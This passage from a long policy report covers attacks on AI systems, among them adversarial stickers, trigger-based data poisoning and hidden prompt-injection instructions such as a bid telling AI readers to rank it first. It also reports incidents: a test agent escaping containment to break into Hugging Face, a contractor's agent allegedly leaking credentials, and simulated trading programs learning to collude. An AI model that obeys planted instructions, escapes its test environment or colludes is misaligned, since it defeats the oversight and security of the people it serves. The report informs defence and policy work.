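Random noise of the same size pushes the total up about as often as down, so most of it cancels out. Its typical effect is:

√150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.04

The attacker's change is nearly 400 times as strong. Real models are more complicated than this sum, but Goodfellow and his colleagues argued that they are similar enough for the reasoning to hold. A model that has worked for years despite dust, rain and poor cameras may therefore fail the first time somebody chooses the noise to fool it.

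An enemy can rarely edit the picture inside a drone's computer, so he has to change the scene in front of the camera. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a model mistook it for a speed-limit sign in about 85 per cent of the video frames they filmed from a moving car. They designed the stickers with full access to the model, which an enemy would not normally have. But Szegedy's team had found that pictures altered to fool one model often fooled others too, so an enemy could practise on a model of his own.

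Cruder tricks can also work. Paul Scharre recounts in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) that engineers spent days training a system to detect US marines, then challenged eight of them to approach it unseen. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a fir tree. All eight reached it undetected. The system had learned what walking marines look like, and its training had not included tricks like these.

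Defences against attacks on AI systems have a poor record. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recently published defences and defeated six completely and a seventh partly. NIST warned in January 2024 that no foolproof protection existed.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also tamper with the data a model learns from, which is called data poisoning. In 2017 Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg trained a model on pictures of road signs, including some stop signs that carried a small sticker and were deliberately mislabelled in the data. The model mistook most stop signs with the sticker for speed-limit signs, but it identified ordinary signs about as well as a model trained on clean data, so a normal accuracy test would not have exposed the tampering. This resembles the trap door that air force testers hid in Multics in the 1970s,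 except that a model contains no short run of bad instructions for a reviewer to find.

In October 2025 the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence that an attacker can poison large language models with as few training documents as small ones. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would have to control a certain share of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. The three organisations trained language models, which learn to continue a piece of text, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added documents to the training text in which a trigger phrase came just before gibberish. Adding 250 of these documents made models of every size produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared, but adding 100 did not work reliably.

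The largest model had learned from about 260 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The 250 documents contained about 420,000:

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016 per cent

The experiment made models produce gibberish, an effect that is easy to cause and to notice. It did not establish that so few documents could teach a model something subtler, such as writing insecure code when given a signal. The models were also much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

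An attacker still has to get his documents into the training data, but this may not be hard when developers collect that data from the open web. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought enough expired web addresses to control 0.01 per cent of the pictures in some widely used collections.

### Instructions hidden in documents

Prompt injection became widely known in September 2022, when programmers showed that a sentence in the material a language model was processing could override its developer's instructions. In February 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the more dangerous indirect form, in which the attacker, without interacting with the model directly, places instructions on a web page or in an email that the model later reads.

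Suppose a procurement officer asks an AI system to compare ten bids, and one bidder has hidden an instruction in white type for any AI reader to rank his bid first. The system receives the developer's instructions, the officer's request and all ten bids as a single run of text, and predicts what comes next. It has learned that some parts usually deserve more weight than others, but nothing in its design stops it from following the hidden instruction.

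Databases once had a similar problem, in which an attacker could type a command into a field meant for a name and the database would carry it out. Engineers solved this by sending commands and data separately, so the database never treats a name as a command. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that this fix is not available for language models, because they have no inherent boundary between instructions and data. It said developers may never eliminate prompt injection, and advised them to limit the damage a system can do if an attack succeeds.

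Developers have trained models to resist these attacks, and simple ones now fail more often. But in October 2025 researchers from several AI companies and universities tested 12 recent defences against prompt injection and related attacks. By adapting their methods to each defence, they defeated most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Even a good defence can fail against a patient attacker. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is:

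1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 per cent

How much this matters depends on what the system can do. A chatbot that follows a hidden instruction may give a bad summary, while an AI agent may send files, change records or run a program.

### Agents that leave their test

An agent can also exceed its authority when no attacker has deceived it. In July 2026 an agent that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Nextgov's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was measuring how well its advanced models could find and exploit vulnerabilities, and had deliberately reduced some of their safeguards. The agent reached the public internet through a previously unknown flaw in an internal service for managing software packages. It then took over another company's code-testing environment and used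 it to exploit two flaws at Hugging Face.

This agent's task was to break into computers, so the episode is weak evidence about how an office assistant would behave. It is better evidence about containment, because one of the best-funded AI developers was running the test on its own systems and an unknown flaw in ordinary software still let the agent out. A former federal chief information officer told Nextgov that anyone who gives an agent a task like this should make sure it can't get out.

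### Project Maven and the responsible-AI memorandum

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017, more than three years after Szegedy's paper, because drones were collecting more video than analysts could watch. According to GAO's October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence*, Maven automatically detects and identifies objects in imagery and video, and directs analysts to unusual activity in near real time.

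Its early trouble came from unsuitable data, not enemy action. Bharat Patel, who worked on the project, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Data is the Hard Part* that much of the data did not contain the targets the models were meant to find, so they performed badly in operations. The team learned to keep collecting new examples. For another project, an army laboratory had no suitable thermal images of tanks, so engineers built a recording box and fixed it beside the sensor. Patel also lists camouflage, deception and poisoned data among the enemy's tools, so people inside these programmes know about the published weaknesses. He now works for Accenture, a large defence contractor, which sponsored the interview.

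Maven was also an early sign that the military could lose an AI supplier. In June 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract for the project after thousands of its employees protested. Other companies continued the work.

The department then adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and in May 2021 the deputy secretary issued a memorandum on "responsible AI" with six tenets covering matters such as oversight, testing and staff. In 2022 the department divided the work into 64 tasks. One aim, GAO notes, was to speed adoption, since commanders would use AI sooner if they had reason to trust it. But Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, told NPR that the 2021 document was only a memorandum and not a department instruction, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

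Other countries have written firmer rules. In November 2024 the British Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that requires each major part of the ministry to appoint a senior officer responsible for its AI. An auditor therefore has a named person to question, but the directive is not evidence of how well British projects comply with it.

### GenAI.mil and the "AI-first" memorandum

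On 9 December 2025 Hegseth announced GenAI.mil, a website that gives military staff access to commercial language models. Arroyo (2025), in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*, reports that the site opened with Google's Gemini, for tasks such as research and writing documents. It could handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. It was intended for more than three million users. Prompt injection had been publicly known for three years by then, and the British centre published its warning the same month.

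A month later the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, set out a much broader policy. In a memorandum of 9 January, Hegseth told the armed forces to become "AI-first" and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its makers and users intend. His orders included these:

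| Subject | Order |
|---|---|
| New models | Be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and make this a main criterion in buying them |
| Approvals | Remove "blockers", among them authorisations to operate, testing and certification |
| Other rules | Set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not in law |
| Data | Justify any refusal to share data with the department's AI office within seven days |
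| Contracts | Include "any lawful use" language within 180 days |
| Combat | Develop AI agents for planning and decisions, up to the steps that end in an attack |

Hegseth's memorandum is unusual in this history because he openly accepted the risk, acknowledging that AI systems were imperfect but ordering the department to hurry anyway. NORAD's commanders had objected to their computers, and many weapons officials had believed that theirs were secure.

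Some of the orders address real problems in the earlier record. M-code receivers will take decades to reach every weapon, and Ukrainian units could not wait months for approval to change a radio. Hegseth also required designs that let the department replace one component without the original contractor's help, which would allow it to drop a flawed model quickly. A newer model may be safer as well as more capable.

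But 30 days is little time for testing. One weapons programme told GAO it could need months to test a single patch, and a new model may change a system's behaviour in far more ways than a patch does. The 2021 tenets rest on a memorandum, so the Barrier Removal Board could presumably waive them too.

The reporting lines also favour speed. GAO notes that the chief digital and AI officer, who oversees responsible AI, used to report directly to the deputy secretary. Since August 2025 the officer has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, who now runs the Barrier Removal Board and receives monthly figures on how fast projects deploy.

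### The case for speed

The department justifies its AI policy by pointing to competition. *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* presents the policy as a way to extend an American lead. Hegseth told staff at SpaceX in January that committees which took months or years to act were "unacceptable", KJZZ reports. The under secretary, Emil Michael, has argued that the department historically used too little AI, according to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. GAO is less enthusiastic, but agrees that adversaries are investing heavily.

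A force that waits for flawless AI will never adopt it, just as a force that had waited for a guidance signal nobody could jam would still be dropping unguided bombs. Delay can also lead to more deaths if an enemy finds targets faster. These are good reasons to adopt imperfect systems in general.

It is less convincing as a rule for every system. Hegseth gave no estimate of either risk, and the balance between them is likely to differ between a program that fills in travel forms and one that proposes targets. A clerk can check the forms, and errors in them can do little harm, but an error in proposing a target may kill people before anyone notices. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also disputes that caution and speed are opposites. He told Military Times that responsible AI should mean the same as AI that works in operations (*Pentagon AI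 oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026). He thinks troops need to learn from testing when a system is likely to fail, so that they know when to overrule it.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the department discovered that it depended on one supplier. After American forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January, Anthropic asked Palantir, the contractor that supplied its models to the military, whether the operation had used Claude. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic called the question routine, but Palantir and the Pentagon saw a possible threat to their access. Michael said he realised that a safeguard or a refusal might stop the software during the next raid, and that the department was "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative."

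Anthropic and the Pentagon were also arguing over a contract. Anthropic wanted to bar the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and in lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. When they could not agree, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Hegseth declared the company a "supply-chain risk" and said no military contractor could do business with it, as Built In recounts.

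Hours after Trump's order, US forces attacked Iran. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude during the strikes to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. Olson adds that the military would need months to remove Claude. Its use that day does not by itself prove that the military depended on it, because staff must have planned the strikes before the order and had no reason to change tools midway. It is also not public how far officers relied on Claude's suggestions or how often these were wrong.

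The department gave itself six months to phase Claude out of its classified networks. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that technicians could replace one model with another in minutes, but people who had learned to rely on Claude would take much longer to retrain. Some parts of the government apparently found Claude hard to give up. Months after the designation, Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* relayed a Financial Times report that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was using an Anthropic model with about six of the company's engineers on site.

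The courts have not settled the dispute. Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) reports that a federal district judge ruled in late August that the department's actions against Anthropic were "illegal and baseless". Anthropic seems to have done worse in a separate case challenging the designation, since it asked the full federal appeals court in Washington on 13 October to rehear that case, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

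Each side had a reasonable concern. A commander cannot let a company decide during a battle whether his software will work, and a company may doubt that its product is fit for some of a customer's intended uses. The failure Michael feared had not happened. But Google's withdrawal from Maven had shown in 2018 that an AI supplier might object to military work, so the department had eight years' notice of this kind of risk.

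On 31 August 2026 the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil. Vincent quotes an unnamed official who said the department was building a system that "prevents AI vendor lock". Both models met the security requirements for handling sensitive unclassified data. ChatGPT's first uses are mostly paperwork for planning, policy, logistics and administration.

With three suppliers, the department can carry on if one refuses, fails or goes out of business. It gets much less protection against prompt injection, because all three sell language models that process instructions and data together. An injection that works on one may work on the others. Geer made the same objection to backing up a computer with another of the same design.

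### What ten answers can tell about 378 projects

On 14 October 2026 GAO published its review of how the department was applying the tenets. It surveyed ten parts of the department, including the armed services, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command, about one AI project each. Some projects recognise targets automatically, and others use AI agents. The department had counted 378 projects by February 2026, and its officials thought the real total was higher. The figures below come from KJZZ, Military Times and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

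| Subject | Finding |
|---|---|
| Risks in operation | Six officials had identified some; four had not |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it; three did not know |
| Requirements that matched the tenets | Four projects had none |
| Bodies to oversee AI | Nine of the ten organisations had set them up or begun to |
| Department's responsible-AI staff | 3 of 10 authorised posts filled in February 2026 |
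| The 64 tasks from 2022 | 29 unfinished in April 2026 |

GAO cautioned that the ten projects cannot represent the whole department. Even if it had drawn them at random, three uncertain answers out of ten would be consistent with a true share between about 7 and 65 per cent. The answers do show that at least three of the organisations were building AI although their own respondents did not know whether anyone would monitor it afterwards.

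Every system used in war has risks, and an official who has identified one has at least looked. The four officials who had found none may therefore be the greater worry, unless their projects were at an early stage, as some were.

The survey ran from June to August 2025, before GenAI.mil opened and before Hegseth's memorandum, so it cannot measure the effect of either on safety. The figures for staff and unfinished tasks are stronger evidence that oversight was understaffed while adoption sped up, because they are more recent and cover the department's whole programme instead of a sample. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the empty posts during a reorganisation. The department had already cut most of the civilian posts in its operational test office.

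The council that coordinates responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because staff were busy writing guidance on generative AI. Officials from four organisations said they ran into problems in those months that colleagues could have helped with. Bot Mutiny cites two other complaints from the report. The Marine Corps could not use the responsible-AI tools on classified systems, and the Air Force said it could not see enough of the data or workings of companies' proprietary models. The second complaint is especially serious for data poisoning, because a buyer who cannot see the training data has to trust that the seller checked it.

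Another GAO audit, *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, recommended that the department and three other agencies require officials to collect lessons from their AI purchases. All four agreed. Without such a rule, one programme may repeat another's mistakes.

The department also accepted GAO's two recommendations on the council and its staff, but had carried out neither by 22 October. In September three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, had complained in a letter that agencies were putting rapid adoption and experiments ahead of effective governance.

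### A contractor's agent on a military network

On 29 October 2026 WIRED reported that an Accenture contractor had connected a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to a sensitive Pentagon system. Constantin (2026), in *Accenture contractor’s Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network*, summarises the report, which relied on unnamed sources:

1. The contractor gave the agent a login so that it could write code and set up cloud servers. This gave it an administrator's access and took it past the normal login controls.
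2. The agent worked for two months on a system that several intelligence agencies use. The system is part of NIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for unclassified information, which connects to the internet.
3. To do its work the agent also used the internet, and it appears to have sent the login details, other passwords and a map of the network to an outside website.
4. NIST had flagged that website as high risk, because a flaw there could let attackers give instructions to a coding agent and steal passwords.

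Accenture told WIRED that the allegations had been "thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit", and that it had met its legal and contractual obligations. It did not say who had investigated them. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* adds that the company did not make clear whether it was denying the connection or denying that data had left the network. The Pentagon would not comment on its networks.

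WIRED's sources said Accenture should have told the government within 72 hours and did not. Nobody has publicly established that the reporting rule applied. There is no public evidence that an attacker used the website's flaw or the details that may have been stolen.

Most of the alleged failure would have been familiar in the 1990s. A trusted insider gave away a password and opened a path between a protected system and the internet. The agent made this worse because it could use the access for weeks and hidden text on a website could have redirected it. An authorising official can accept a system's risk only if someone has described the system to him, and a personal account that a contractor connects on his own would not appear in the documents.

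The Pentagon keeps its secret and top-secret networks apart from the internet, and no one, including WIRED's sources, has claimed that the agent reached them. Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, warned in IBTimes UK that malicious code could behave normally on an unclassified system and then act differently after someone copied it to a classified one without a proper review. The agent was writing code and saving it into the system, so the department would have to check that code as well as change the passwords.

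## 2023 to 2026: AI enters finance, power and water

Hegseth ordered the American armed forces to adopt AI quickly. Banks and utilities had no such order, and most chose AI for themselves, as stock exchanges had once chosen their own computers. Banks moved fast, but mainly in work that staff could still check. Utilities were more cautious, at least officially.

### What financial firms use AI for

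The most detailed recent figures come from Britain, where the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, published a survey of 196 firms in October 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), 86 per cent used AI, up from 75 per cent in 2024 and 58 per cent in 2022. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the mix of firms and the questions changed between surveys, and that most of the detailed findings come from 105 firms that answered in full.

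The regulators' survey doesn't represent the whole industry. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a broader survey from early 2025, in which only 21 per cent of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI. Large firms adopt AI far more often than small ones. In the regulators' survey, ten firms accounted for 43 per cent of all the AI systems reported.

| Use of AI in the 2026 survey | Share |
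|---|---|
| Systems used in operations and IT | About 31% of systems |
| AI agents of any kind | 80% of firms |
| Agents with broad autonomy | 2% of firms |
| Agents that approve customer outcomes, execute trades or start payments | Under 10% of firms, even counting plans |

Two per cent of 105 firms is about two firms. Most agents recommended an action, and a person decided whether to take it.

These figures understate how much AI affects decisions about money, because a program can affect those decisions without being an agent. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) describes a European Central Bank (ECB) study that found banks and asset managers increasingly used AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management. Even if a loan officer signs every refusal, he may be relying on a score that he can't check.

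Nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). ECB president Christine Lagarde said that most uses involved limited autonomy but that agents were beginning to take on more discretion in areas such as trading strategies. In the United States, GAO reported in May 2025 that financial institutions were using AI for purposes including trading and credit decisions.

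### Many firms, few suppliers

The three largest cloud and computing companies accounted for 79 per cent of the provider relationships that British firms reported. The three largest sellers of access to AI models accounted for 54 per cent. These are shares of relationships, not spending, so they measure dependence only roughly. But Lewis Silkin adds that firms rated many of their cloud suppliers as critical and hard to replace, and only a minority had tested a plan for leaving one.

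Failures at shared suppliers have already disrupted banks. In October 2025 an outage at Amazon's cloud business affected several in Britain, including Lloyds and Halifax. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank cited more recent outages at Microsoft and Google as a reason not to rely on a single provider. These were failures of ordinary cloud computing, and customers noticed them immediately.

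A shared AI model could also fail without going offline. If a supplier's update caused a model to misjudge self-employed borrowers, every lender using it might start making the same mistake on the same day, with no outage to alert them. Buyers would have difficulty noticing the error, since 77 per cent of firms relied on deep technical understanding of the AI they built themselves, but only 24 per cent did so for AI they bought. The ECB study found that institutions could share a risk even when they used the same technology for different tasks.

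### Similar models that sell together

If many firms use similar models, they may all get the same advice to sell in response to the same news. By the formula for the 1987 crash, a first fall of 4 per cent grows to 5 per cent if each 1 per cent fall causes enough selling to lower prices by another 0.2 per cent, and to 8 per cent if that figure is 0.5. Similar models could raise the figure because more firms would react to a fall at the same time.

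Some evidence suggests that language models tend to make the same mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. So if a bank chooses a different supplier from its rivals, its model may differ less from theirs than it expects.

Two Federal Reserve economists, Anne Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, had language models play a laboratory game that researchers had used to study herding among human traders. The models relied more on their own information than people did and followed the crowd less, though the economists could still make them herd by changing the instructions they were given. This result suggests that AI might calm some kinds of panic, but each model in the game received different private information, whereas real firms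 often read the same news.

In November 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee considered what might happen when many AI agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The committee looks for threats to the whole financial system. Nobody has yet traced a market fall to such agents. The Flash Crash of 2010 involved much simpler programs that followed fixed rules.

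### Programs that learn not to compete

Trading programs might also learn to hold back from competing, though nobody has told them to and they cannot communicate. Two traders have an incentive to do this whenever they know something the market doesn't. Suppose both know that a share is worth $12 more than its price, and every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by $1:

| What they do | Price rise | Profit |
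|---|---|---|
| Each buys 4,000, his best choice if the other buys 4,000 | $8 | $16,000 each |
| Each holds back and buys 3,000 | $6 | $18,000 each |
| One buys 3,000 and the other cheats by buying 4,500 | $7.50 | $13,500 and $20,250 |

Both traders do better if they both hold back, but each is tempted to cheat. When they hold back, other investors lose, because the price stops $6 short of the share's real value instead of $4 short.

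Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji tested whether programs could learn to hold back in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. Their simulation worked roughly like this:

1. The computer draws a true value for an asset and reveals it to a few trading programs.
2. Each program chooses how much to buy or sell. Other simulated traders add random orders.
3. A simulated dealer sets the price. He can see the total of these orders but not who sent them.
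4. Each program notes its profit and adjusts its estimate of how well that choice works in that situation.
5. The programs repeat this over a very large number of rounds, until their behaviour settles down.

The programs earned higher profits than competing traders would have, and they did so in two ways. When there were few random orders, the price revealed whether someone had traded heavily. The programs learned to respond to a suspicious price with a period of aggressive trading, which made cheating unprofitable.

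When there were many random orders, the price revealed too little for this to work. The programs held back anyway, because of a flaw in how they learned. If a large order lost money through bad luck, a program gave orders of that size a low score and stopped placing them. The score was then never corrected, even though large orders made money on average. All the programs had this flaw, so they all became too cautious. Prices then carried less information, and the market became less liquid, meaning it was harder to trade without moving the price.

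The experiment shows that this kind of collusion is possible, but not that it is common. The programs were simple and built alike, and they trained for far longer in an unchanging market than any real trader could. A newcomer could also undercut a group of cautious programs. The closest real-world evidence comes from a study by Stephanie Assad and colleagues of German filling stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only after both had adopted the software.

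Regulators would find such behaviour hard to punish, because competition law generally requires an agreement. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, warned in November 2026 that trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and reduce the supply of willing buyers and sellers. He did not ask for new regulations. Legal 500 reports that he compared agents with human employees, who also sometimes pursue aims different from their employer's.

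| Route to wider harm | What people have observed | What remains a model or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Heavy concentration; cloud outages that hit several firms | A faulty AI model that misleads many firms at once |
| Similar models selling together | Models that share mistakes; simpler programs that worsened past crashes | A crash made worse by modern AI |
| Learning not to compete | Higher margins at some German filling stations | Collusion between AI traders in financial markets |

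### Models that find old flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company said the model had found thousands of serious ones, including one in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave selected companies access so they could repair their software first.

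Anderson's arithmetic about bugs helps to explain why this worried bank supervisors. Take his product with a million bugs, each needing a billion hours of testing to find on average, and suppose AI multiplies everyone's testing by 1,000:

| Who is testing | Hours a year | Bugs found in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker without AI | 1,000 | 1 |
| Attacker with AI | 1 million | About 1,000 |
| Defender without AI | 10 million | About 10,000 |
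| Defender with AI | 10 billion | All but about 45 |

If the attacker gets the tool first, he finds about 1,000 ways in within a year. If the defender gets it first and repairs everything he finds, an attacker with the same tool would find one of the remaining 45 about every 20 years. The numbers are only illustrative, because real bugs vary a lot in difficulty. But the example shows why an old flaw has become more dangerous to leave in place. Flaws used to stay hidden partly because looking for them was tedious, and that protection disappears when searching takes little effort.

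It also shows why the same tools can help with repair, provided that the repairs reach the machines, which is much harder for some owners than for others. A patch can reveal the flaw it fixes, so anyone who takes months to install it is exposed in the meantime. Some old weaknesses are part of a machine's design. If a pump controller was designed to obey any command it receives, the owner has to replace it or shield it from the network.

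*AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) summarises the views of experts whom the US National Academies consulted. They expected AI to favour attackers at first and perhaps defenders later. They thought restricting access to the best models could gain time but would not provide lasting security. This is informed opinion, and the experts pointed out that AI's abilities were developing faster than anyone could measure them.

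### How supervisors responded

Within days, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chairman Jerome Powell had called the heads of large American banks to a meeting about Mythos, Bloomberg reported in April.

The European Central Bank wrote to the large banks it supervises. A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI enabled cybersecurity threats* names Mythos among the models that had shortened the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. The law firm adds that BaFin, the German regulator, had also increased its attention to banks' cybersecurity. On 25 June the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system as a whole, issued a formal warning, according to Campagne's *The ECB and ESRB’s wake-up call* (2026). The board wanted operators of payment and settlement systems to review their defences thoroughly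 and supervisors to make sure those systems were adequately protected, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026).

British regulators paid more attention to using the models for defence. On 2 September the FCA published a review of how firms were preparing, and the Bank of England published an article on the harness, the tools and controls that surround a model. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience* says firms found the harness mattered more than the choice of model. A model may produce a long list of possible flaws, but staff still have to confirm each one, write a fix and test it.

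A bank that uses AI in this way also takes on new risks. It has to decide how much sensitive information to give the model, and it may come to depend on the supplier for its defence as well as its ordinary work. The bank can reduce that dependence by building the harness so that it can switch models.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, that more capable AI had made cyber attacks and operational failures a more prominent threat to financial stability. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, called on countries, especially China, to cooperate in testing new models before and after release.

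### Advice for power and water companies

Comparable figures on AI in utilities are scarce. Many uses are fairly harmless, such as predicting when a pump will need maintenance, but the risk is much greater if a model can adjust the pump.

In December 2025 CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the agencies' term for industrial control systems and similar equipment. They set out four principles:

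1. Understand how AI can fail, and train staff accordingly.
2. Use AI only where there is a good reason, and consider what data it needs and what the vendor controls.
3. Decide who is responsible for it, and keep testing it.
4. Keep people in charge, and make sure the equipment can fail safely.

The agencies advised utilities that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions. They preferred designs that send data out of the control network for analysis, so that the AI has no connection back to the equipment. They also warned that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. Geer had the same concern about automation.

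The advice is sensible, but a utility can follow it only if it knows where AI is in use. Suppliers may add AI features to equipment the utility already owns, and employees may use AI without asking.

### Unapproved use

Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) studied this second problem, which they call shadow AI, in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*. Between December 2025 and April 2026 they interviewed 32 managers and executives at 27 Australian organisations in communications, energy and water. Interviewees said staff were using AI tools without approval at every organisation except one, which had blocked such tools early. The users included some administrators with special access to computer systems. Some interviewees guessed that 80 or 90 per cent of their colleagues used unapproved tools.

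The researchers describe three ways in which this weakens security:

- Employees paste internal information into outside services, past the controls that are supposed to keep it in.
- Software that a company has already approved gains AI features that nobody has assessed.
- The company has no record of what the AI did, so investigators may be unable to reconstruct a mistake.

The interviews revealed no major incidents and no sign that anyone was using unapproved agents or letting unapproved AI perform safety-critical work. People typed questions and read the answers. This is only partly reassuring, because a company that keeps no record of such use might not recognise an incident that resulted from it.

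The sample was also small, and the researchers recruited it through professional networks. Senior managers may not know what a technician does on his own phone. The study is good evidence that unapproved use is widespread in these organisations, but it can't establish a rate for utilities in general.

Several of the same researchers also reviewed the academic literature in *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), which found a mismatch between laboratory studies and working infrastructure. Laboratory researchers often assume they can inspect a model and test it offline, but a grid operator has to run equipment continuously, has few opportunities to test anything, and may be using a vendor's model that it cannot inspect.

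The paper illustrates the danger with an invented case. A grid company uses an AI assistant that consults manuals and past incident reports. An attacker alters one of these documents, and during an emergency the assistant recommends a switching action that is plausible but unsafe. A tired operator accepts it, and other software then reuses the same false information. The attacker never touches the control system. The paper recommends limiting what an assistant can do and access, and requiring a person's approval for important actions. These measures would help, but a person did approve the action in this case, so the operator would also need an independent way to check it.

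### Which rules bind

By December 2026, most new documents on AI in these industries were advisory, and the binding rules were mostly older laws that apply whether or not a company uses AI.

| | Binding | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| British finance | Existing law on conduct, consumer protection and managers' responsibility | The FCA's examples of good and poor practice |
| EU finance | The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer risk, incident reports and suppliers | The systemic risk board's warning |
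| American finance | The Market Access Rule for brokers; Regulation SCI for exchanges; the duty to tell rejected borrowers why | |
| International finance | | The Financial Stability Board's 12 "sound practices" |
| American utilities | Security standards for the main grid; risk assessments and emergency plans for water systems serving more than 3,300 people | The CISA principles |
| Australian infrastructure | A 2018 law that requires risk programmes and incident reports | The CISA principles |

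The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial regulators across the world's largest economies. In its June consultation, the FSB (2026) offered its practices as options for firms to choose from. In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), Skadden notes that the practices are not new international standards, but expects them to influence supervisors. The ECB's letter has more force than ordinary advice, since a bank that ignored it could have trouble showing that it complied with DORA.

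Older rules can work well for AI agents. The limits in the Market Access Rule apply whether a clerk, a forgotten software function or an AI agent sends the orders. In October 2026 four British regulators likewise stated that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it.

Rules for individual firms do less about suppliers that many firms share. The EU has gone furthest in regulating these suppliers. In November 2025, its regulators designated 19 technology companies as critical to finance under DORA, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and can now oversee them directly. In the United States, GAO found in 2025 that the credit union regulator still had no authority to examine the technology companies that credit unions rely on.

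The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told Parliament on 13 October 2026 that he was not asking for new powers over AI. Six days later the FCA published guidance that, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), created no new regulatory expectations. But the FCA confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents would extend to significant AI failures and near misses. Danzig had proposed something similar for cyber attacks.

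## Which lessons carry over from computers to AI

Regulators had older computers in mind when they wrote most of the rules that now cover AI in banks and utilities. How well those rules work will depend partly on how closely AI resembles older software. Several writers have drawn different lessons for AI from the history of computing. Some want developers and governments to take more care before AI spreads, while Danzig mainly wants the government to hurry.

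### The arguments from history

Marcus Comiter made an early case for care in adopting AI in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in 2019. He argued that altered images and poisoned data exploit the way AI systems learn, not a programmer's mistake, so nobody can patch the weakness like an ordinary bug. The weakness is well known but has no remedy, unlike most computer security flaws, which are hard to find but fairly easy to fix. He also argued that companies had connected infrastructure to networks faster than they defended it, and that the resulting problems would have been easier to prevent than to solve later.

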